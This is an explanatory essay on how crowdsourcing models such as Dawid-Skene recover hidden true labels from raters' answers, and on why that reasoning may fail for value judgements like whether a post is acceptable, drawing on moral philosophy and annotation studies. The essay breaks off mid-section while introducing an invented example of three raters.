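# Why latent human value judgements behave differently from latent class labels

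## How crowdsourcing recovers a hidden true label

A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model assumes but nobody observes directly. Researchers infer it from things they can record, as when a psychologist estimates a child's ability from test answers or a doctor diagnoses a disease from its symptoms. When people label data, the latent variable is usually the correct label. Several raters (people who label, score or compare items) look at the same photo, sentence or X-ray and give different answers, and a statistician infers from those answers alone which one is probably right.

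Statisticians have had methods for inferring a hidden true label from several people's answers since the 1970s, and a large industry now relies on them. ImageNet, the photo collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million labels from about 25,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024). Developers of large language models also buy crowd labels, to bring the models' replies closer to what people want. Their raters answer a different kind of question, such as whether a reply is harmful, which of two replies is more helpful, or whether a piece of advice is right.

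The statistics behind both kinds of work usually rest on the one-true-label assumption: each item has a single correct label, the same for every rater, and raters report it with error. Disagreement then counts as noise. Few people would dispute this assumption when raters are asked whether a photo shows a dog. But two people who disagree about whether a joke is harmful may both have understood the question, thought it over and answered sincerely, and nobody can look up which of them is right. How much of the existing method still works in that case depends on what it requires. Those requirements are easiest to see on a task with an undisputed right answer, such as the dog photo.

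### Counting votes

The obvious method is to ask several raters and take the majority answer. If each rater is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7 this is 0.78, and with five raters it rises to 0.84. For p = 0.4 the majority of three is right only 35% of the time, less often than a single rater, and adding raters lowers the figure further. Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini (2013), in *Crowd Labeling*, give the general formula and find that adding raters helps when p is above 0.5 and hurts when it is below.

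Majority voting gives every rater the same weight, which is risky on a paid marketplace because some workers click through the questions as fast as they can. A requester with a full answer key could weight raters by their accuracy, but would then have no need for raters. Weighting raters by how often they agree with others requires no answer key, but it can mislead, as Passonneau and Carpenter explain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question will agree on the wrong answer 4% of the time by chance, and two raters who are always wrong will agree perfectly. A better method has to distinguish raters' accuracy from their agreement with each other, using only their answers.

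### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, supplied a method for estimating each observer's error rate when the patient's "true" response (the quotation marks are theirs) is unknown. Their problem came from medicine, where patient records contain errors.

The Dawid-Skene model starts with class proportions, such as 20% of photos showing a dog and 80% not. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each possible answer. A rater who recognises 90% of the dogs and wrongly sees a dog in 20% of the other photos has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). A perfect rater has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that among photos that do show a dog, whether one rater misses it doesn't affect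 the probability that another rater misses it.

A full confusion matrix for each rater is more useful than a single accuracy score because it distinguishes useless raters from biased ones. A rater who answers "dog" for 90% of photos, whether or not they show a dog, has two identical rows, so their answers cancel out of the calculation. A rater who just answers "dog" too readily may agree poorly with everyone else but still be informative, especially on the rare occasions when they answer "no dog".

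Write πₖ for the share of items in class k, and θⱼ(k, l) for the probability that rater j answers l when the true class is k. The probability of all the answers y₁ to y_J that one photo receives from J raters is then

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

The probability of one photo's ratings is a sum over the classes the photo might truly belong to. Each term is the class's proportion multiplied by every rater's probability of answering as they did if that class were the true one. The product of these sums over all photos is the likelihood. Fitting the model means finding the proportions and matrices that maximize it.

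If we already knew the class proportions and the raters' confusion matrices, we could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden label. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, adapted here from word meanings to photos, the result contradicts the majority vote. Dogs appear in 20% of photos. The first rater recognises 75% of the dogs and sees a dog in 40% of the other photos; the second has rates of 65% and 30%, and the third 90% and 20%. On one photo, the first two answer "dog" and the third answers "no dog". Multiplying the class proportion by the probabilities of these three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 if there is a dog and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 if there is none. The first number is 11% of the total, so the photo has only an 11% chance of showing a dog, because dogs are rare and the third rater is the best of the three. Ibrahim and colleagues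 report that the chance of a wrong label shrinks exponentially as more raters join, but they warn that this holds only when the correct matrices are known.

In practice, neither the matrices nor the labels are known. Dawid and Skene estimated both with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps.

The expectation step takes the current estimates of the proportions and matrices as given and uses Bayes' rule to compute a soft label for each photo, which is the probability that it shows a dog. One photo might get 0.11 and another 0.97. The maximisation step then takes the soft labels as given and uses them to re-estimate the proportions and matrices. A photo with a soft label of 0.11 counts as 0.11 of a dog and 0.89 of a non-dog. The new share of dogs is the average of the soft labels. The new θⱼ(k, l) is the total weight of class k among the photos to which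 rater j answered l, divided by the total weight of class k among all the photos that rater j labelled. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

The algorithm needs a first soft key, which can come from the vote shares. For example, two "dog" answers out of three give 0.67. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", but it guarantees only that no round lowers the likelihood. It may stop at a local peak, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the starting point carefully.

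### Forty-five patients and no answer key

Dawid and Skene tried the model on ratings from five anaesthetists, who scored patients' fitness before an operation on a four-point scale. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) describe the data and refit the model in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. The anaesthetists worked from a standard form for each of 45 patients. One rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated every patient once, giving 315 ratings. Neither analysis models the passage of time. Both treat the three passes as separate draws from a single confusion matrix, so if the anaesthetist rated a patient differently on a later pass, the model can only treat the difference as chance error.

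The refit puts about 37% of the patients in class 1, 41% in class 2, 14% in class 3 and 7% in class 4. For a patient who truly belongs in class 1, the first anaesthetist answers 1 with probability 0.86, 2 with probability 0.10, and 3 or 4 with probability 0.02 each. When the five anaesthetists err, they are usually off by one point on the scale. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model assigns almost all the probability to one class.

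The third patient is one of the exceptions, with a probability of 0.62 for class 2 and 0.38 for class 1. Those figures average over all the parameter values that fit the data reasonably well. When Pullin and colleagues used only the single most probable set of values, the same patient's probability of being in class 2 rose to 0.98. EM also returns a single best set, often with some error rates of exactly zero, which is implausible for human raters. A single set gives overconfident results here because the model, with four classes and five raters, has 63 free parameters, and 315 ratings are too few to estimate them precisely.

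Nobody outside the group of five had established how fit these patients were, so "error" in this data set means deviation from a pattern that the five produced together. Wilson, Williams and colleagues, including Skene, came close to saying this in a follow-up study, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980). They asked ten anaesthetists to judge 200 patients, estimated each patient's "true" category by maximum likelihood, and compared each anaesthetist with the consensus on a scale from optimism to pessimism. A pessimist on that scale rates patients as less fit than colleagues do. To find out whether the pessimist was wrong about the patients, the researchers would have needed an independent check, meaning a way to find the right answer other than asking more raters.

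When researchers have an answer key, they can hide it from the algorithm and count the mistakes afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues collect such results for three data sets from Mechanical Turk. On 108 bird photos with 39 raters, majority voting got 21.3% of the labels wrong and the Dawid-Skene model, fitted by EM, got 12.0% wrong. On 800 pairs of sentences, where 164 raters judged whether one sentence follows from the other, the error rates were 10.3% and 7.3%. On a document retrieval set with 19,033 items and 762 raters, they were 34.9% and 30.0%. The model beat majority voting on all three sets, though it removed only about a seventh of the errors on the document retrieval set. More mathematically complex methods can also do worse than majority voting. One that gives each rater a single accuracy number, and that its inventors designed for tables in which every rater labels every item, got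 49.1% of the sentence pairs wrong, about the same as random guessing.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 crowd raters per sentence. For most sentences, the model assigned one meaning with high certainty, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly. This certainty is the probability of a label if the answers arose in the way the model assumes. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as the conventional procedure.

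### Why three raters can be enough

The soft key comes from the grades and the grades come from the soft key, so why should the procedure arrive at the truth rather than some other consistent answer? This is a question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) says that identifiability fails when two different sets of parameter values assign the same probability to every possible observation.

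Crowdsourcing can't recover the true labels from a single rater's answers. Suppose someone answers "dog" to 60% of the photos. It could be that 60% of them show a dog and the rater is perfect, or that all of them do and the rater misses 40%. It could also be that half of them show a dog, and the rater recognises 90% of those but sees a dog in 30% of the rest. Even a million more labels from the same rater would not show which explanation is right. Swartz and colleagues plot every combination of dog frequency and rater accuracy that produces this 60% figure, and the combinations form a twisted surface in the space of possible parameters.

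Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of observable frequencies gives a rough idea of how many raters are needed. For a yes-or-no question, one rater gives three unknowns (the share of dogs and the rater's two error rates) but only one frequency. Two raters give five unknowns and three frequencies, since the frequency of the fourth possible pair of answers follows from the other three. Three raters give seven unknowns and seven free frequencies. Equal counts don't guarantee that the equations can be solved, but these can be, and a simplified version can be worked out by hand.

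Suppose half the photos show a dog, and each rater is as likely to err on those photos as on the others. We code "dog" as +1 and "no dog" as −1. For a rater who is right with probability p, let a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who never errs. The rater's answer equals the truth multiplied by +1 when the rater is right and −1 when the rater is wrong, and the average of this multiplier is a. If we multiply two raters' answers on the same photo, the truth appears twice and drops out, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. This leaves the product of the two multipliers, whose average is a₁ × a₂ because the raters err independently. Since both answers are equally common, this average is also the correlation between the two raters, which anyone can compute from the answers without knowing what any photo shows.

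Take three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that their values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first and second agree on 74% of the photos, the first and third on 66%, the second and third on 62%. The correlations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A statistician who has only these three correlations, c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃, can write

a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So a₁ = 0.8, and the first rater's accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. Applying the same formula to the other two raters gives a₂² = 0.36 and a₃² = 0.16, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. This recovers all three accuracies without an answer key. Two raters would not have been enough, because their single correlation of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.98 and 0.75 as well as 0.9 and 0.8.

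The formula relies heavily on the raters making mistakes independently. If their accuracies stay the same but the second and third raters share some blind spots, they might both be wrong on 10% of the photos instead of the 6% that independence implies. Their correlation would then rise from 0.24 to 0.40, and the formula would put the first rater's accuracy at 0.81, the second's at 0.89 and the third's at 0.76. It would rank the best rater second and overestimate the two who share mistakes. The problem can't be detected from the three correlations, because all three are needed to estimate the three unknown accuracies, which leaves none to test the independence assumption.

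The general case replaces each a with a whole confusion matrix. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, write the table of two raters' joint answers as R₁₂ = A₁DA₂ᵀ, where A₁ and A₂ hold the confusion matrices and D holds the class proportions. It is the same idea as a₁ × a₂, with the truth summed out. When there are many classes of unequal size, a table of how often each triple of answers occurs fixes all the parameters under a condition that goes back to the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. Call the distribution of answers that a rater gives to one true class that class's profile. The Kruskal rank of a rater's matrix is the largest number r such that any r of its profiles are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted combination of the others. For K classes and M raters it is enough that

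rank₁ + rank₂ + … + rank_M ≥ 2K + M − 1

With two classes and three raters, the threshold is 6 and no rank can exceed 2, so all three raters' matrices must have rank 2. This means each rater must respond at least somewhat differently to dogs than to non-dogs. If one rater purely guesses, the result no longer applies. In the small example, a₃ = 0 makes c₁₃ and c₂₃ both zero, so the formula for the first rater becomes zero divided by zero. With ten classes, the threshold is 22 and three raters with full-rank matrices reach 30, so the matrices need not all have full rank.

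Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, recount that nobody understood the identifiability of the model when Dawid and Skene proposed their algorithm. Researchers first proved identifiability for special cases such as yes-or-no labels and then, using three-way tables, for many classes. Three-way tables need a lot of data because three raters have to label the same items often enough to fill every cell. Tables for pairs of raters fill up faster, but they identify the model only under further conditions, roughly that for every class the crowd includes a rater who hardly ever mistakes another class for it.

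### Putting names to the classes

Even unlimited data can't resolve one ambiguity. The equation a₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, a₁ = −0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.1. If all three values of a change sign together, every correlation stays the same. The raters would give exactly the same answers if they were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time instead of 90%, 80% and 70%, and every photo that seemed to show a dog showed none. With K classes, there are K! ways to shuffle the names, or 24 for the anaesthetists' four-point scale.

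Only an outside assumption can break the tie. In the yes-or-no example, it is enough to know that one particular rater does better than a coin flip, because the correlations then show whether each of the other two does better or worse than chance. More often, analysts assume that raters beat chance on balance. Swartz and colleagues compare several ways to make this precise. A strict version requires the correct answer to be more likely than any given wrong one, whatever the true class. A looser version, for two classes, requires only that a rater's two error rates add up to less than 1. Pullin and colleagues also fit the model to dentists who looked for decay on X-rays, and one of the five recognised 99% of the healthy teeth but only 41% of the decayed ones. That dentist fails the strict version, because a decayed tooth more often got the answer "healthy", but meets the looser one, because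 the error rates of 0.01 and 0.59 add up to 0.60. The default settings of the program by Pullin and colleagues include a similar assumption, a weak prior belief that each rater is right with probability 0.6.

If most of a crowd reliably gives wrong answers, assuming that most raters are usually right leads to the wrong labels. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model cannot distinguish true answers from false ones when too many raters are adversarial. A popular misconception would have the same effect, even without malice.

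### What the method assumes

The Dawid-Skene model draws its power from four assumptions, all of them comfortable for dog photos.

1. All raters share one label per item. Every confusion matrix refers to the same hidden class, and only for that reason does the truth cancel when two raters' answers are multiplied together. The formula does not check this, and it will return tidy accuracies for raters who are answering by different standards.

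2. Given that label, errors are independent. In the 2019 paper on pairwise tables, Ibrahim and colleagues themselves call this debatable. Raters with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and a blurred photo can fool everyone at once. Statisticians have extended the model with a difficulty for each item or with groups of similar raters. The repairs add further latent variables, and Ibrahim and Fu note that the identifiability of models with item difficulty remains unclear.

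3. Raters are better than chance on balance. Without this the classes have no names.

4. The label exists before any rater gives an answer. There was a dog in front of the camera or there was not, and the raters' opinions came later and changed nothing.

The mathematics uses all of these except the last. The hidden class in the algorithm is whatever variable makes the raters' answers independent of one another, and such a variable may turn up in answers to any question. Pullin and colleagues point out that in most latent class models the analyst can choose the number of classes, for instance by how well each number fits. The Dawid-Skene model fixes it at the number of answer options, so that the analyst can read the matrices as skill at recognising those categories. To call the result ground truth (the answer against which ratings count as right or wrong), the analyst must already believe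 that there is one. Pullin and colleagues aim to estimate the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", and Ibrahim and colleagues list medical diagnosis, sentiment and art among the areas where an objective ground truth may be missing. Both still treat the class as given, which is reasonable when the task is to build the estimator.

Raters often give feedback on AI outputs by reading two replies to the same request and picking the better one. The usual tool for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from the 1950s and gives each output i a hidden score sᵢ. The probability that a rater prefers output i to output j is 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), so it depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary,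 as the names of the classes were. Developers typically train a neural network to compute the score from the text, fitting it to maximise the likelihood of the raters' choices, and then train the AI system towards outputs with high scores. The basic model has no confusion matrices or any other term for the rater, so each output has one score that applies to everybody. If 27 out of 100 raters choose the output with the lower score, the model treats their choices as noise around a ranking that it assumes all 100 share.

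## What would make a value judgement true or false

A value judgement is a judgement that something is good or bad, acceptable or unacceptable, or better or worse than something else. A class label only sorts an item into a category. Raters may have to give both for the same text. Suppose a woman writes on a forum that a stranger on the bus shouted a slur at her, and she spells the word out. Her post contains a slur, which anyone can confirm by looking the word up. One rater judges the post acceptable because she is reporting abuse that she suffered. Another judges it unacceptable because the word hurts readers whoever repeats it. The raters agree about what the post says, who wrote it and why, but still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

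Class labels have unclear cases too. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) mentions raters who disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. It says an item may lack a ground truth because the task is underspecified, or because reasonable people who fully understand the task hold different opinions. A requester can fix the first problem by deciding whether pictures count. A clearer question wouldn't help with the woman's post, because both raters already understood what was being asked.

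Low agreement is a poor guide to whether a question is about values. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, reused a data set of 400 moral rules of thumb. For each rule, 50 raters estimated what share of people would agree with it, on a five-step scale from under 1% to over 90%. That is a factual question, which a good poll could answer. Yet the raters agreed no better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance).

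### Manifest, pattern and projective content

Researchers who code newspapers and television programmes have long had to deal with questions of both sorts. In 1999 Potter and Levine-Donnerstein divided the content that coders look for into three kinds. Manifest content is on the surface, such as the number of times the name Susan appears in a document. Latent pattern content takes some inference, but the cues are in the material, as when a sign of sarcasm reverses the meaning of a sentence. For latent projective content, readers must draw on what Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, quoting the 1999 paper, call their "pre-existing mental schema". ("Latent" here describes unstated meaning in a text, a different use of the word from "latent variable".)

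A rater with a word list can treat "does it contain a slur?" as a question about manifest content. Whether the writer is using the slur or quoting someone else is a question about pattern content, which the rater infers from cues in the text. "Is it unacceptable?" is a question about projective content, because the answer draws on the rater's own judgement.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, apply the division to AI labelling. They imagine a classifier that separates evaluative religious speech from factual statements. They expect raters to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a claim about which religions are most peaceful is evaluative, but to split over a sentence that pities some suffering men and ends "Bless them!" They conclude from cases like this that projective items have no single correct label.

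Sorting questions by what raters draw on when they answer doesn't establish whether the answers can be true or false independently of what the raters think. A dentist reading an X-ray draws on years of experience, but the tooth is decayed or sound whatever the dentist thinks. We need a separate argument to find out whether a label for a value judgement could be true in the same way.

### An argument in three premises

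1. Agreement among raters is evidence of truth when they are responding to the same fact.
2. Agreement about values may have another source, such as a shared upbringing or a shared interest.
3. For values, we have no independent check that would tell us which source produced the agreement.

So when a statistical model recovers a "true value label" from ratings, nobody has yet shown that the label is true. Moral truths may still exist, and this label may be one of them. This position is closer to moral scepticism, which denies moral knowledge, than to moral relativism, which makes moral truth relative to a culture or society. Ancient Greek philosophers who noticed how much morals vary also leaned towards scepticism more often than relativism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*.

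The first premise is ordinary probability, but it depends on the raters making their errors independently. Suppose half of a set of photos show a dog, and ten raters who are each right 80% of the time all answer "dog" to one of them. If their errors are independent, each answer multiplies the odds that the photo shows a dog by four, which brings them to about a million to one. If nine of the raters copied the tenth, the odds are four to one. The answers are the same in both cases, so the answers to that photo alone can't show whether the raters judged it independently.

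Raters can come to share values without copying each other. *Moral Disagreement* (Tersman, 2021) discusses the philosopher John Mackie's proposal that moral codes reflect ways of life: people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. It also describes research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on the American South, where a "culture of honor" permits harsh responses to minor insults. They traced this culture to settlers from herding regions such as Scotland, where a reputation for violent retaliation helped protect a family's cattle. Raters brought up in that culture could agree that a violent reply to an insult is acceptable, and the history of cattle theft would explain their agreement. Self-interest can have a similar effect, because people resist moral views that condemn their own conduct; raters who eat meat, for example, may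 agree that doing so is acceptable whether or not it is.

The mathematics cannot distinguish these cases from cases where raters detect a truth. Suppose the three raters in the earlier example were following a local custom, and their answers matched it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The formula would return the same three figures, but they would measure conformity to the custom. Fleisig and colleagues make a related point about "bias". If the average rating counts as the truth, any rater far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. But that rater may belong to the community that a post insults and understand the post better than the others do, in which case the average may reflect the other raters' prejudice.

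Mackie's explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist, as Tersman notes, so it doesn't show that the shared view is false. Most people who know that the Earth is round learned it at school, but that doesn't make their agreement less reliable, because someone at some point took measurements. Agreement about values would be in the same position if someone had checked them.

A critic of the argument should therefore challenge the third premise by looking for a way to check value judgements. People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about its effects, and research could settle that part of the dispute, but not how much each effect matters. Ethicists have thought about that question longer than most raters, but utilitarians and Kantians still disagree over what makes an action right, and polling ethicists would mean asking more raters. A consistency test can catch a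 rater who condemns a joke about one group and accepts the same joke about another, but it can't show which verdict to give up. Some philosophers have considered whether humans have a special ability to perceive moral truths. If people had this ability, the third premise would be false, but a requester would still need to know which raters had it.

Agreement between people with very different upbringings is a better test than any of these. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of eight countries in which people everywhere rated support for mass murder as very harmful, while their ratings of sexually explicit language varied strongly from country to country. A single local upbringing can't explain the agreement about mass murder, but a shared interest in not being murdered still could. The test also works best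 on items that nobody needed a statistical model to label.

### If moral truths exist

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what people think or do. They do not think disagreement alone is a reason to abandon this view, since scientists disagree too. They argue that much moral disagreement is compatible with there being a true answer. Some of it is only apparent. Two societies might accept the same deeper principles, yet polygamy might be acceptable in one and not in the other because their conditions differ. Realists attribute other disagreements to ignorance of the facts, self-interest, prejudice or too little reflection. They also point to questions on which people have converged, such as slavery. Some realists accept that certain moral questions have no definite answer, as long as others do.

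But a realist who wants to recover the truth from ratings needs raters whose errors are independent. Realists attribute disagreement to prejudice and self-interest, which people of the same class, period or religion tend to share, so the raters' errors are unlikely to be independent. If most of a crowd shares a prejudice, the model will tend to overestimate the accuracy of the raters who have it, just as the formula overrated the two raters with shared blind spots, and to underestimate the accuracy of the few who don't. A panel of slaveholders asked whether slavery was acceptable might have produced very confident labels. A realist would call those labels wrong, but would need grounds other than the ratings to do so.

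Other accounts tie moral truth to what people would judge under good conditions, when they know the relevant facts, are free of bias and have thought the matter through. The philosopher David Wiggins, whom Tersman quotes, wrote that a truth will "under favourable circumstances command convergence". Defining truth as a group's actual consensus would be simpler, but it would make the group right by definition. On these accounts, truth depends on how the raters would judge after reflection, whereas a rating from a paid labelling task records how they judged that day. Agreement of 80% might become 95% or 40% after reflection. Asking people to think harder would help only up to a point, because philosophers disagree about what good conditions are, including whether emotion distorts moral judgement or is a source of moral insight.

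People might also fail to converge however long they reflected. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich think the difference over honour and violence in the United States is a plausible example, because ignorance of the facts doesn't seem to explain it. They call this conclusion tentative, and Tersman adds that nobody has shown the difference would survive systematic reflection.

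### Disagreement without a mistake

Perhaps two people can disagree about a value and both be right. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines this as a case where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Suppose Olivia believes that Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity believes that he isn't. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully. Kölbel thinks most people would say that neither is at fault.

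A short proof seems to rule out disagreements in which neither person is mistaken. Suppose Olivia believes Matisse is the better painter and Felicity believes he isn't. If he is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken either way. The proof doesn't depend on the subject being painting, so it applies to every disagreement.

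A realist can accept the proof and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this ignores a distinction people commonly make. When two people disagree about how many chairs are in a room, they assume that somebody has miscounted and look again, but they don't do this when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A simple relativist says instead that Olivia and Felicity are each describing their own preferences and so aren't contradicting each other. Kölbel replies that a belief about Matisse must be different from a belief about my own preferences. Suppose I think on Monday that Matisse is better, study the paintings on Tuesday, and change my mind on Wednesday. I would then say that my Monday belief about Matisse was false, although it was true on Monday that I preferred him.

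Kölbel's own solution changes the premise about mistakes. Each person has a perspective, a function that assigns truth values to propositions, and it is a mistake to believe something that is untrue in one's own perspective. Olivia and Felicity can then believe contradictory things without either making a mistake. For some propositions, such as the number of chairs, the rules for forming beliefs do not allow perspectives to differ. John MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) develops a related position, that the truth of a claim can depend on the standards of whoever assesses it. A spectator can then say, by their own standards, that at most one of the two women is right.

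Opponents doubt that this view leaves room for real disagreement. Zouhar's *In Search of Faultless Disagreement* (2014) examines three notions of disagreement that might allow both sides to be correct and finds none satisfactory. Dugas raises a similar worry against Kölbel. Moral cases are also harder for the view than taste. Kölbel lists moral value among the candidate topics but argues mainly from taste, where the intuition is strongest. Nobody thinks a person is wrong for liking or disliking sardines, but someone who wants the woman's post removed may well think that a rater who would keep it is wrong.

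If Kölbel is right about acceptability, the Dawid-Skene model has no single hidden class to recover. A rater with an estimated accuracy of 70% might have answered correctly every time by the standards that apply to that rater, and the 30% counted as errors would reflect differences in perspective. But a rater who skims the woman's post and wrongly concludes that she is insulting somebody would be mistaken from any perspective.

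### Making a ground truth by writing a rule

A requester can avoid these disputes by changing the question, and Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In descriptive annotation, the requester wants to know what raters believe and encourages them to answer for themselves. In prescriptive annotation, the requester writes one belief into detailed guidelines and wants raters to apply it whatever they think, so raters answer "Does this break rule 4?" instead of "Is this wrong?"

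They compared the two on 200 Twitter posts, which 60 raters in the UK labelled as hateful or not. A descriptive group of 20 answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A prescriptive group of 20 answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group of 20 answered the second question with only a short definition of hate speech as content that is abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members.

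| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A Fleiss' kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The control group agreed no more than the descriptive group, which suggests that the detailed guidelines raised agreement and the more objective wording did not. Röttger and colleagues had chosen posts on which three earlier raters split two to one, so all three groups would probably agree more on ordinary posts.

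Both questions can have true answers. The descriptive question is about the rater, so two raters who answer it differently may both be telling the truth about themselves. The prescriptive question is about the post and the guidelines. This makes it more like labelling the dog photos, because an expert can check an answer against the text of the rule. If raters disagree, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the requester can retrain the rater or rewrite the rule. A platform's decisions also depend less on which moderator sees a post, and outsiders can read the rule and object to it.

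When raters apply a written rule, the value judgement lies in the choice of rule. If rule 4 forbids slurs even in quotation, raters will agree that the woman's post breaks it. If the rule makes an exception for people reporting abuse, they will agree just as firmly that her post is fine. Their agreement shows that each version of the rule is clear, but not which version to choose. Whoever writes the rule makes that choice, and Röttger and colleagues warn that it may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it.

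Clear rules can also fail to capture what they were meant to capture. Kraus and Kroll retell a case from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein in which UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on reaching high agreement. They reached it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

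No set of rules covers every case. A whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators in 2021, and Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Where the rules are unclear, raters use their own judgement. Sang and Stanton cite a study of two expert moderators whose agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.46.

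### Judging the features and judging the violation

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that verdicts change when raters only record the features a rule forbids and a computer applies the rule. They wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code forbade three features. For example, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive in appearance. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each code, and 20 raters from a pool of 3,373 judged each item under each condition.

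One group recorded whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. If a rater ticked any of them, the researchers counted the item as a violation. A second group read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified the verdict. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the first condition "descriptive" and the second "normative". On their definitions, both of Röttger and colleagues' paradigms count as descriptive, because both collect assessments of facts.)

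The feature group produced more violations under all four codes, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap in the share of raters finding a violation was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. A gap of 15 points can reverse a majority. For example, 12 of 20 raters might tick a forbidden feature on a borderline dog while only 9 of 20 say that the dog breaks the code. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, and on 63% of the meals on which the feature group was divided.

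When Balagopalan and colleagues compared the features one at a time, 11 of the 12 still received more ticks from the feature group, so the gap doesn't seem to come only from raters having three questions, and so three chances to tick "yes" by accident. Missing context doesn't explain the gap either. In a further condition, the researchers told raters the purpose of the question, for instance to find dogs that would suit small indoor spaces, and the difference from the rule group remained. The size of the gap could be quite different on a real platform, because the study used invented codes and items picked because at least one forbidden feature was arguably present.

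Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a bad description, but ruling that it breaks the code could make someone lose their pet. Raters in the rule group may have needed a clearer case before they ticked the same box. If so, concern about harm affected the labels even though the rule was explicit and listed only observable features.

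The gap also appeared in AI models trained on the labels. When the rule group had found no violation, models trained on the feature labels were more likely to report one than models trained on the rule group's own labels. Training on the feature labels reduced accuracy, on average, by about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

This counts as a loss only if the rule group was right. Balagopalan and colleagues think it arguably was, because such a system is meant to reproduce the judgements people make when they apply a rule. A landlord who wanted the pet code enforced to the letter might prefer the feature labels. The code doesn't settle how much benefit of the doubt a dog's owner should get, so somebody has to make a further value judgement before either set of labels can serve as the ground truth.

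## What happens when raters hold different values

A requester who has not decided whose standard should count can still collect ratings and fit the Dawid-Skene model. As with dog photos, the output is a confident label for every item and an estimated accuracy for each rater. A few small calculations show what these results mean when the raters hold different values. The crowds are invented and some figures are approximate, but the formulas are the same ones that worked for the dog photos.

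### Three raters who make no mistakes

Ruth, Sam and Tom judge whether forum posts are acceptable. None of them ever misreads a post or changes their mind, and each accepts half of the posts. Sam and Tom have the same values and always agree. Ruth accepts some posts that they reject, such as those that quote a slur to report abuse, and rejects an equal number that they accept, such as jokes about religion. She disagrees with them on 40% of the posts.

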